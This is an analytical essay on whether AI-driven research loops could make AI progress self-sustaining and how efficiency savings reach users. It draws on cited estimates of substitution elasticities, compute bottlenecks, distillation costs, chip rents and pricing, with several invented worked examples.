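Cunningham and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of these loops. One more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, appears to be worth about 15% to 30% more copies of a model. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points if the company uses the gain to train a better model. Each copy of that model would be worth two to four copies of the old one. Doubling run-time efficiency lets the company run exactly twice as many copies with the same computing power.

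On this estimate, the loop through ability is at least as strong as the loop through running cost. But the estimate of 15% to 30% could be well off, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. It also treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, and the example of Radford and the first-year students is meant to show that they aren't.

The ability loop is also slower, because the company has to train and test a new model before it gains anything. In the fastest case in the table of closing times, the 10x gap closes in about ten months, which would leave time for only two or three new generations if each took four months. Forethought replies that better training methods shorten training runs, so the delay could shrink as the loop goes on.

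Amdahl's law can also stall a loop that has been speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues show this happening when AI is good at improving only one of two algorithms that a system needs.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress had become self-sustaining. They looked at a loop in which better training methods produce a more able model, which then speeds up research into better training methods. They showed that this loop accelerates when the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

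1. **The return to research.** They assumed that training efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which makes this 1.
2. **The gain in ability from training efficiency.** Each 2.7-fold rise in training efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the index, so this is 6.5. (The factor is 2.7 because the calculation uses natural logarithms.)
3. **The gain in research from ability.** This is how much one more point raises research effort.

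The product is greater than 1 if the third number is more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive with the same people and chips.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI had almost no effect on engineers' productivity at that time. In a poll for Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold of 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

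The estimate of 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Research also needs chips, so a gain in people's productivity raises total research by a smaller percentage. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may be worth more than that, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

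The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast training efficiency has been growing, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5x to 10x a year. The next table varies only that growth rate and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly growth in training efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
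| 2.5x | Pre-training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x | Pre-training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x | All of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x | All of training | 2.1 | 7% |

If the 10x estimate were right, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. For instance, the calibration leaves out the recent growth in computing for coding agents, because companies don't publish how much of their research spending goes to it.

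A second way to estimate the gain per point uses the rule that, in a well-divided research budget, each input's elasticity equals its share of the cost. A point is worth 15% to 30% more copies, so even at 30%, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on AI researchers for one point to raise research effort by 15%. At a 6% share, which was a generous estimate for OpenAI, one more point would raise research effort by only 1% to 2%.

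This is far below 9%, and it may be too low. The method assumes that companies already spend the best amount on AI, but a company that expands its use of agents as fast as OpenAI did has probably been spending too little. Even so, a true value between 2% and 9% would leave the loop short of 15%.

The same method measures the loop through running cost, which the calibration doesn't include. The strength of this loop is the return to run-time research, about 1.06, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on AI researchers. If that share is 6%, the strength is about 0.06. The loop through ability has a strength of about 0.56 at 9% a point. The two add up to roughly 0.6, but self-sustaining acceleration needs more than 1.

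Revenue can add to this total if a company spends its earnings from better AI on more chips. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out a general rule for combining such loops and found that several can accelerate together even if none could alone. A loop through sales with a strength of 0.5 would raise the total from 0.6 to above 1. Cunningham and colleagues say that checking this would require five more elasticities, including how much a given gain in ability raises a company's income. They also expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower.

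In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks is overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is better evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026 than evidence of what human-level AI would do, because a system that could do all of a researcher's work would change the share of research that AI does.

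### How much AI speeds up researchers today

The calibration depends heavily on researchers' beliefs about their own productivity, and such beliefs have been wrong before. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. They took about 19% longer with AI, and they overestimated the time it saved them by about 40 percentage points.

METR's larger follow-up study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, a post on a personal blog. With AI, returning participants took 18% less time and new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown. Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, far short of a fourfold gain.

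This experiment probably missed some of the largest gains. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. In a February update, METR (2026) suggested shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay to reduce the problem. It also planned to use questionnaires and records of people's actual work.

In one such questionnaire, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI affected their work, distinguishing speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but this large gain in speed adds little value if the project didn't need the chart. Value is closer to what the loop requires, because a company cuts its costs only by finding useful improvements.

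The median worker METR surveyed reported that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked about value in three differently worded questions, such as how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Workers put the gain in value at 2x in March 2026, compared with 1.3x when they looked back to March 2025, and they expected 2.5x by March 2027. The multiplier therefore rose by about half in one year and was expected to rise by only a quarter in the next, which isn't what people would predict if they felt the loop speeding up.

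The next table shows what each answer would mean for the calibration if it described the same 16 points of progress. The comparison is rough because METR surveyed people in many kinds of technical work, who used a variety of models.

| Reported gain | Source | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 4x productivity | Poll of Anthropic staff | 9% |
| 3x speed | METR survey | 7% |
| 2x value | METR survey, highest median | 4% |
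| 1.4x value | METR survey, lowest median | 2% |

Even the survey's value figures may be too high. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier experiment. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

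When researchers become more productive, research speeds up by a smaller factor. METR guessed in July that doubling the overall pace takes a 3.5-fold gain in productivity. If that relationship holds at other levels, a twofold gain in value makes research about 1.5 times as fast, and a 1.4-fold gain about 1.2 times. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make it a little over twice as fast. Over 16 points of progress, that is a speedup of about 5% a point, roughly a third of the threshold.

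## Would shortages of computing power, data or judgement stop the loop?

Cheaper AI gives a company more research labour. But research also needs chips to test ideas, examples to train smaller models, and judgement about what to try and whether a change is safe to install, and extra copies can't directly supply these. If any of them runs short, adding copies achieves less and the loop slows down.

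### When extra researchers can replace test runs

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 test runs a week. Each idea takes one week of a researcher's time and one test run, so the company tests 100 ideas a week. If it doubles its researchers but buys no more chips, it still tests only 100. Economists call inputs like these complements.

Now suppose that a researcher who spends two weeks on an idea can design a test that needs only a third of the computing. With 200 researchers, the company can test 140 ideas a week, 80 the quick way and 60 the careful way, using all the researchers' time and all the chips. Labour can therefore partly substitute for computing.

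The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. If σ is 2 and chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use 2% more computing per worker. A standard formula turns σ into research effort. If labour and experiments both start at 1 and matter equally, it is:

*research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ*

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and experiments. In the next table, experiments stay at 1 and only labour rises.

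| σ | Effort with 2x labour | With 10x labour | With 1,000x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many researchers the company adds. But a company that had only ever doubled its staff could hardly tell most of these rows apart.

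The first costly copies also wouldn't add enough research labour to move far along this table. In the invented example of a company with 2,000 people and 100 copies on a fixed budget, making copies 100x cheaper raises research labour only 5.7-fold. The next table shows how a need for experiments changes that company's closing times.

| What research needs (invented) | Years to close 10x | Years to close 100x |
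|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Labour and experiments, σ = 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Labour and experiments, σ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| Labour and experiments, σ = 0 | 2.7 | 11.2 |

If the supply of experiments is fixed, closing the 10x gap with the researcher takes only slightly longer, because people do most of the work in those years anyway. Closing the 100x gap with the office worker takes at least two years longer.

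### Evidence from four companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. The more easily the companies could replace researchers with computing, the more they should have increased their computing per researcher.

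Companies responded very strongly to changes in the relative price of computing, which gave an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much computing per worker when the relative price of computing halves. Research labour and computing would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the loop.

Whitfill and Wu then counted large experiments instead of calculations, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if they couldn't do without large experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable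 from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took one press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. In Epoch AI's figures for the same year, OpenAI's research computing was ten times the size of its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

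The staff counts also mix researchers with other employees, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. In every check that Whitfill and Wu ran, the two versions gave very different estimates. However, when they calculated chip prices differently, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

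Ho and Whitfill use the middle case, σ = 1, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimate that computing takes 59% to 75% of research spending at a leading company, so labour gets a weight of about a third. This weight divides every estimate of the return to research by about three, which puts them all below the threshold of 1. For example, the rough figure of 1.06 for run-time research would fall to 0.35.

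### Could better researchers manage with smaller tests?

Epoch AI had earlier used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that the loop would fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold. Tom Davidson responded in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Estimates from the wider economy imply that unlimited research labour would speed up AI progress by a factor of between 2 and about 100. Davidson found a limit below 10 implausible after asking AI researchers what they would do with abundant labour. They could design each test better, stop failing runs early, optimise every layer of the software and test ideas on smaller models, an option with no equivalent in manufacturing.

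He also doubted that factory data apply to AI research. Studies usually observe the ratio of workers to machines changing by about a factor of two, while AI could raise research labour by many factors of ten. Studies over longer periods find more substitution, perhaps because firms reorganise to use the input they have most of. And factories hired more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

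Efficiency gains can free up computing power for more experiments. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a test model, the same chips run twice as many tests. A faster kernel for serving models helps less, because it speeds up only the tests that run a finished model.

Davidson's critics can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models are useful. He answered that training runs had grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet progress hadn't slowed. A reader commenting on the post argued that computing for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years and human labour only 1,000- to 10,000-fold, so if each strictly needed the other, one of them should be nearly worthless by now.

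Davidson concluded that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that the shortage of computing matters little until research labour has grown by several factors of ten. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computing within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10% to 40%. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* predicts strong bottlenecks but still gives something like a 15% chance of a gain that large. The two estimates are closer than the arguments behind them suggest, and if human-level AI were 100 times too expensive, making it affordable would take a much smaller gain.

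Ho and Whitfill call for experiments that would test this directly. A company could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare what they invent. It could also check how many methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The company would learn more from these tests than outsiders can from wages and chip prices, though few organisations can afford the training run needed to check a method at the largest scale. One reader of their post thought existing research already covered most of this, and would rather study which real research tasks AI can't yet do.

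### Ideas that pay off mainly at large scale

Small tests might also miss the most valuable ideas. By one estimate, better methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They trained small models, swapped one modern feature at a time for its older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same quality. Most features reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the features they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

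Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more computing. If the trend continues up to the computing budgets of 2023, the advantage reaches about 350x. A better rule for dividing a budget between model size and training text multiplies efficiency by another 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could explain.

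This weakens Davidson's argument from history. Progress may have continued despite fewer large experiments because companies kept enlarging their training runs, which kept producing gains from two old ideas. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on ever-larger runs. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if gains depend on scale, a new method can also bring more capability at a fixed computing budget when that budget is large, and a leading company would at least start with a large one.

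The largest models in these experiments had only about 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusion extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude. Epoch also thinks better training data explains much of the progress, since models improved in the year before its article with little growth in training computing power. If better data is the main cause, a fixed stock of chips is less of an obstacle.

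### Which savings are cheap to test

All of that evidence concerns training. Savings in running costs are usually cheaper to test, but how cheap depends on the kind of work.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing researchers used to develop 36 methods behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine took a negligible amount. Most of the nine do the same mathematics faster, so nobody has to train a model to check that they work, although testing some of them took hundreds of chips at once for a short time.

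The experiments for FlashAttention, a faster kernel that gives the same answers, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Those for multi-head latent attention, a new design that shrinks the key-value cache, took 1.6 × 10²³, about 250 times as many. On chips that do 10¹⁵ operations a second and rent for $3 an hour, the experiments would cost about $500 and $130,000 at full speed.

Both sums are trivial for a company that spends $10 billion on computing, but they leave out failed attempts and the later work of showing that a method is still effective in a large model. GPT-4.5's final training run cost $130 million or more, about a thousand times as much as the published experiments on latent attention. For methods that needed more than a negligible amount of computing, the amount needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year.

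Some design changes take little computing power to test. Grouped-query attention also shrinks the cache, and its experiments took only about 2 × 10²¹ operations, partly because the researchers converted models that were already trained instead of training new ones.

The table ranks the main ways of cutting running costs, from the least experiment computing to the most.

| Work | What a test needs | Room for further savings |
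|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and load balancing | Replaying records of past jobs | Up to 1.4x in the invented case of unevenly busy machines |
| Kernels | Timing the old and new versions | About 1.5x for arithmetic, 3.3x for memory |
| Decoding | Training many small draft models | Over 15% in OpenAI's latest round |
| Lower-precision numbers | Converting a finished model and testing its answers | At most 4x below 4 bits, with a loss of accuracy |
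| Distillation | Training a smaller model and trying it on long projects | Ends at the smallest model that can do the work |
| New model designs | Training at several sizes, then one large run | Unknown, possibly the largest |

The work that takes the least computing power to test seems to run out first. Multiplying the first three rows gives between 2.4x and 5.3x, depending on whether arithmetic or memory limits the chips. That would lower the invented $5,000 cost of an hour to between about $2,070 and $940, still well above the researcher's $500. The actual reduction would be smaller, because real software never reaches a chip's full speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up and then stalls as the easy parts approach their limits.

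There are exceptions. Better agent tooling takes little compute to test, and it cut token use to a sixth on OpenAI's set of puzzles. Each new chip or model also needs new kernels, so there is always more of this work to do, but much of it only recovers the efficiency the company had on the old chip. To close the rest of a 10x gap, the company would probably need distillation or a new design, which require far more experiments.

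### Agents and experiments on the same chips

As long as human-level AI is expensive, it competes with those experiments for chips. Suppose the invented company has 2,000 researchers and moves $1 billion of its $3 billion annual experiment budget to AI researchers. Suppose also that labour and experiments matter equally, with σ = 1.

| Cost of an hour of AI work (invented) | Copies for $1 billion | Change in research effort |
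|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 100 | Falls 16% |
| $500 | 1,000 | None |
| $50 | 10,000 | Doubles |

At $5,000 an hour, the company loses a third of its experiments to gain 5% more labour. It would do better to rent extra chips for the AI, or to take them from a less valuable use. Kernel work is the exception because it uses hardly any computing power for experiments, so it loses little when they are cut back.

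The cost of experiments also limits how much cheaper research becomes. If each hour of research needs $1,500 of computing for experiments, the rough figure used earlier, then cutting the AI's own cost 100-fold, from $5,000 to $50 an hour, lowers the total from $6,500 to $1,550. That makes research only 4.2 times cheaper, unless the experiments get cheaper too.

### Data for smaller models

Distillation can save a great deal of training computing. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the ability of the older language model BERT with 40% fewer weights. Training it took 3% as much computing as BERT's training, in addition to the computing already used for BERT. If one attempt at distillation took the same share of the computing in GPT-4.5's final training run, it would cost roughly $4 million to $36 million.

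The smaller model also needs examples of the larger one's work, and these are expensive when the larger model costs $5,000 an hour. Producing 20,000 hours of examples would cost $100 million. But a company that already spends $1 billion a year on the AI gets 200,000 hours of recorded work as a by-product, so the number of examples may not be the problem.

Ensuring the quality of the training data is harder. A small model that learns from bad research projects will repeat their mistakes, so without a cheap way to check projects, people would have to pick out the good ones. The company could instead pay its own researchers to produce examples. At $500 an hour, 1,000 complete projects of 500 hours each would cost $250 million.

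If better data has driven much of the recent progress, the cost of that data could limit the loop more than chips do. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

### Judgement, checking and rollout

Good judgement about what to try reduces the number of experiments needed, as well as the labour. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. With σ = 1, a company would need 36 times as many ordinary researchers to get the same speedup. The survey is tiny, but its results suggest that an AI with average judgement would be a poor substitute for a few excellent people, however cheap it became.

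*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a growth model in which only people can do some research tasks, and the share of those tasks shrinks as the technology improves. How fast that share shrinks is a separate question from how cheap copies of the AI become. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so its results cover only whether AI can take over the thinking in research.

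People also have to check the AI's work. If every ten hours of AI work needs one hour of checking, checking the work of 100 copies would take 0.5% of the time of 2,000 researchers. After a 100x fall in cost, the same budget would buy 10,000 copies, and checking their work would take half of the researchers' time. Checking would therefore take little time in the first years but could become the main limit just as the cost gap with the office worker closes, unless the company lets AI check AI.

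Some delays don't depend on labour. Ho and Whitfill argue that even an unlimited number of excellent researchers couldn't make much progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries build on earlier ones. An idea that needs ten successive week-long rounds of tests takes ten weeks.

Installing the improvements takes time too. A careful company tries a new kernel on a few machines before copying it to all of them. Making a system ten times cheaper takes about 230 improvements of 1%, which would take more than four years at one trial a week. Trying changes side by side would be quicker, but gains that look separate often overlap, as the gains from training features did in Gundlach and colleagues' tests. Installing 20 changes at a time would cut the wait to about 12 weeks, but if the system then gave wrong answers, engineers would have to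 work out which of the 20 changes was responsible.

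## Would the savings reach users outside the company?

Suppose the company's improvements cut its cost for an hour of human-level work from a hypothetical $5,000 to $500. It could keep its price the same and sell more hours, or spend the savings on a stronger model. An accounting firm that pays its staff $50 an hour may therefore wait much longer for affordable AI than one would expect from the company's costs.

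### The first system and the newest one

Once a company has built several human-level systems, "the cost of human-level AI" can mean the cost of doing what the first system could do or the cost of running the newest one. The cost of matching the first system should fall quickly, as the cost of reaching a fixed test score has. The cost of running the newest may not fall at all, because a developer that makes each token ten times cheaper can let its next model reason ten times as long, or build a much larger model. If the invented company used its savings this way every year while the cost of the same work fell tenfold a year, the first system's work would cost $50 an hour after two years, and the newest system's would still cost $5,000.

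Recent models have followed this pattern. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the best model cost more to run each year, while it got cheaper to run a model at each older level of ability.

If a model becomes ten times cheaper to run, it makes sense to spend the saving on a stronger model if an hour of the stronger model's work is worth more than ten hours of the old one's. For bookkeeping it usually isn't, because ten copies of the old model can keep ten sets of books. A drug company choosing which molecule to take into clinical trials might prefer one judgement from the stronger model to ten from the old one.

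OpenAI's July price changes fit these two kinds of customer. The company cut the prices of its two smaller models but announced no cut for its best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 20% fall in serving costs applied to Sol too, OpenAI kept that model's share of the saving.

Most office work would need only the first system's ability. But when users compete, as in a lawsuit or a financial market, one side's upgrade makes the other side's older system lose some of its value. Those users may end up paying for the newest system no matter how cheap the old one becomes.

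### Why the price can stay above the cost

When a company can't get more chips, it can sell only as many hours as its chips produce. It sells them to the highest bidders, so the price depends on what the last buyer to get an hour will pay.

Suppose a company uses $10 billion of chips a year to sell human-level work, and its customers would buy 2 million hours a year at $10,000 an hour, 20 million at $2,000 or 200 million at $300. These figures are invented.

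| Cost of an hour | Hours the chips produce | Price that sells them all | Price ÷ cost | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2 million | $10,000 | 2 | $20 billion |
| $500 | 20 million | $2,000 | 4 | $40 billion |
| $50 | 200 million | $300 | 6 | $60 billion |

The cost falls 100-fold, but the price falls only 33-fold. The company sells 100 times as much work at a higher margin. Its cost has fallen to the office worker's wage, but a customer still pays six times that wage. The price would fall faster if the AI had fewer valuable uses. If it had more, the price would hardly fall until the company had more chips.

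The AI company may not keep the whole margin, because the owners of the chips can raise their rents.

### Chip rents and usage limits in 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks what companies pay to rent an H100, one of the AI chips (GPUs) that Nvidia sells, on a one-year contract. The price rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the higher rent, the work in the invented $5,000 example would cost about $6,900. The combined gain of about 1.44x that OpenAI published from faster kernels and a better draft model would only just cancel the increase. Leading AI companies have some protection because they mostly rent on four- or five-year contracts.

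SemiAnalysis expected chip rents to keep rising. It reasoned that if AI tools return 5 to 10 times what they cost, rents could rise a lot before customers stop buying. Its estimate of that return is partly a judgement from using the tools itself, and it helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it isn't a neutral observer.

Later figures support this, at least for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rental prices have risen since January 2026 by 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100, citing data published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

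The level of rents is harder to determine than the direction. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked advertised prices from October 2024 to November 2026. The median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the H100's generation, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. The mix of chips on offer changed, which may explain part of the rise for the newest group.

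A higher rent doesn't always make AI work more expensive, because newer chips do more. Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as the H200 on Epoch AI's index of agent work, so it could rent for several times as much and still do the work more cheaply.

#### Limits instead of higher prices

Many customers pay a flat monthly fee, so a company that is short of chips can limit how much they use. On 26 March 2026, an Anthropic engineer announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowance faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, though weekly limits would stay the same (TechRadar, *Claude serre la vis sur son utilisation aux heures de pointe*, 2026). According to the announcement, quoted in Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*, Anthropic had made many efficiency gains to offset the growing demand, but about 7% of users would hit limits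 they wouldn't have hit before. Those users got less for their money even though Claude had become cheaper to run.

In the same month, Anthropic temporarily doubled its usage limits outside peak hours, according to PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers*. Using chips that would otherwise sit idle costs little extra, so customers who can wait may benefit from savings first. The article also describes daily caps, weekly resets and switches to weaker models across the industry.

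OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video generator, to free up computing power for its main services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026). Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, argued in the article that more efficient models weren't reducing the need for chips, because agents call a model many times for each task.

#### Demand against supply

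In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing about 10x a year, while the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4x. To keep up, software would have to supply the remaining factor of about 2.9 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the yearly gain from better models and software at 3.2x. On these figures, almost all of the software gain would go into meeting new demand, leaving little to lower prices.

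That comparison is rough. Some of the demand exists only because tokens became cheaper, and a token from a tiny model counts the same as one from a large model. Epoch AI's estimates of the levels of supply (500 million to 20 billion tokens a second) and demand at current prices (200 million to 4 billion) also overlap, so they can't show whether a shortage had already begun. The rents and usage limits are better evidence on that question.

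Epoch AI expects a shortage to make the best models more expensive while everyday users move to smaller ones. Those users needn't end up with less capable models than they have now, because Epoch AI also expects small models to match today's best quickly.

### How savings spread

#### Smaller models

A company short of chips has an incentive to sell a distilled model because the same chips can then serve many more customers. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on today's best models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion, or 11 to 58 times as many.

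The smaller model isn't as good, and distilled models tend to be brittle. Outside users might get a cheap version that does well on tasks that take an afternoon, while the company keeps the expensive one for long research projects.

#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models limit what a leading company can charge, though their developers trail the leaders by some months. Suppose open-weight models reach each level of ability and running cost a fixed number of months after the leader. The leader's cost is then always lower than theirs by the amount that costs fall in that time, and the leader can't charge much more than the open-weight models cost to run. The next table gives the largest markup this allows.

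| Open-weight lag (invented) | If costs fall 5x a year | If costs fall 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5x | 1.8x |
| 6 months | 2.2x | 3.2x |
| 12 months | 5x | 10x |

If costs fall 10x a year, an hour of the AI's work would cost the leading company $50 after two years. If competitors were six months behind, the leader could charge about $158, and customers would get the $50 price half a year later. The markup could be larger if the leader had secret kernels or its own chips, or if nobody released the weights of a human-level system.

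Open weights remove the AI developer's margin but not the chip owner's. They can also add to a chip shortage. SemiAnalysis cites strong demand for open-weight models as one reason for long waits for new Blackwell chips in early 2026.

#### Competition between leading companies

Rivals can also force prices down, but only if they have spare chips. A company whose chips are all in use gains nothing by undercutting a competitor, because it couldn't serve the customers it won. Competition should therefore lower the prices of small models, which need few chips, before those of the largest ones. OpenAI's July price cuts, made while it faced pressure from cheap Chinese models, fit this pattern.

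AI companies' leads over their competitors are short, which gives them reason to charge a lot while they can. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earned about $2 billion, after paying to run all its products, in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Even so, Sevilla and colleagues note that profits are often high in markets with only a few sellers, because customers have few alternatives.

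Their estimate of OpenAI's gross margin over those months, about 30%, is much lower than the 70% compute margin OpenAI reached in October 2025, mainly because the compute margin leaves out free users. Those users took 40 to 50% of the computing OpenAI used to run its models in 2025. Savings can therefore reach the public as free use, even when prices don't change. No company would give away hours of a system that costs $5,000 an hour, but it might give away a few minutes of one that costs $5 an hour.

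### How many workers one company could supply

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. If a company with a bill that size used every chip to run the hypothetical human-level AI, the table shows how the work the AI would do compares with that of the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, an estimate cited in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). The comparison assumes a full-time worker does 2,000 hours a year.

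| Cost of an hour (invented) | Hours a year | Full-time workers | Share of US knowledge workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 8 million | 4,000 | 0.004% |
| $500 | 80 million | 40,000 | 0.04% |
| $50 | 800 million | 400,000 | 0.4% |

After a 100x fall in cost, the AI is as cheap as an office worker, but the company has enough computing to replace at most one knowledge worker in 250. If it used half of its chips for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, it could replace one in 500. Doing the work of all 100 million knowledge workers at $50 an hour would take $10 trillion of computing a year. To do it with $40 billion, the AI would have to cost $0.20 an hour.

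Li and Bye reach a much larger number. Running day and night, the 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Their estimate covers every chip that the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could support, rather than one company's chips, and it is for today's agents, which are far cheaper to run than the hypothetical system. An hour of a current agent's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, because agents can work much faster than people but the quality of their work varies.

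AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, is even more optimistic. It projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Running continuously, they would do as many hours of thinking as about 210 million full-time workers. By comparison, 6% of the $40 billion bill in the invented example pays for 24,000 workers at $50 an hour. The forecast assumes large gains in efficiency and specialised chips for running models, so anyone who accepts it must also accept a very low cost per hour.

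If agents stay as cheap as Li and Bye assume, a glut of computing is possible. Selling a fifth of that computing at today's prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' combined revenue is on course for roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If customers would spend only $1 trillion, companies would have to cut prices by 62 to 81% to sell that fifth, and outside users would get the savings quickly.

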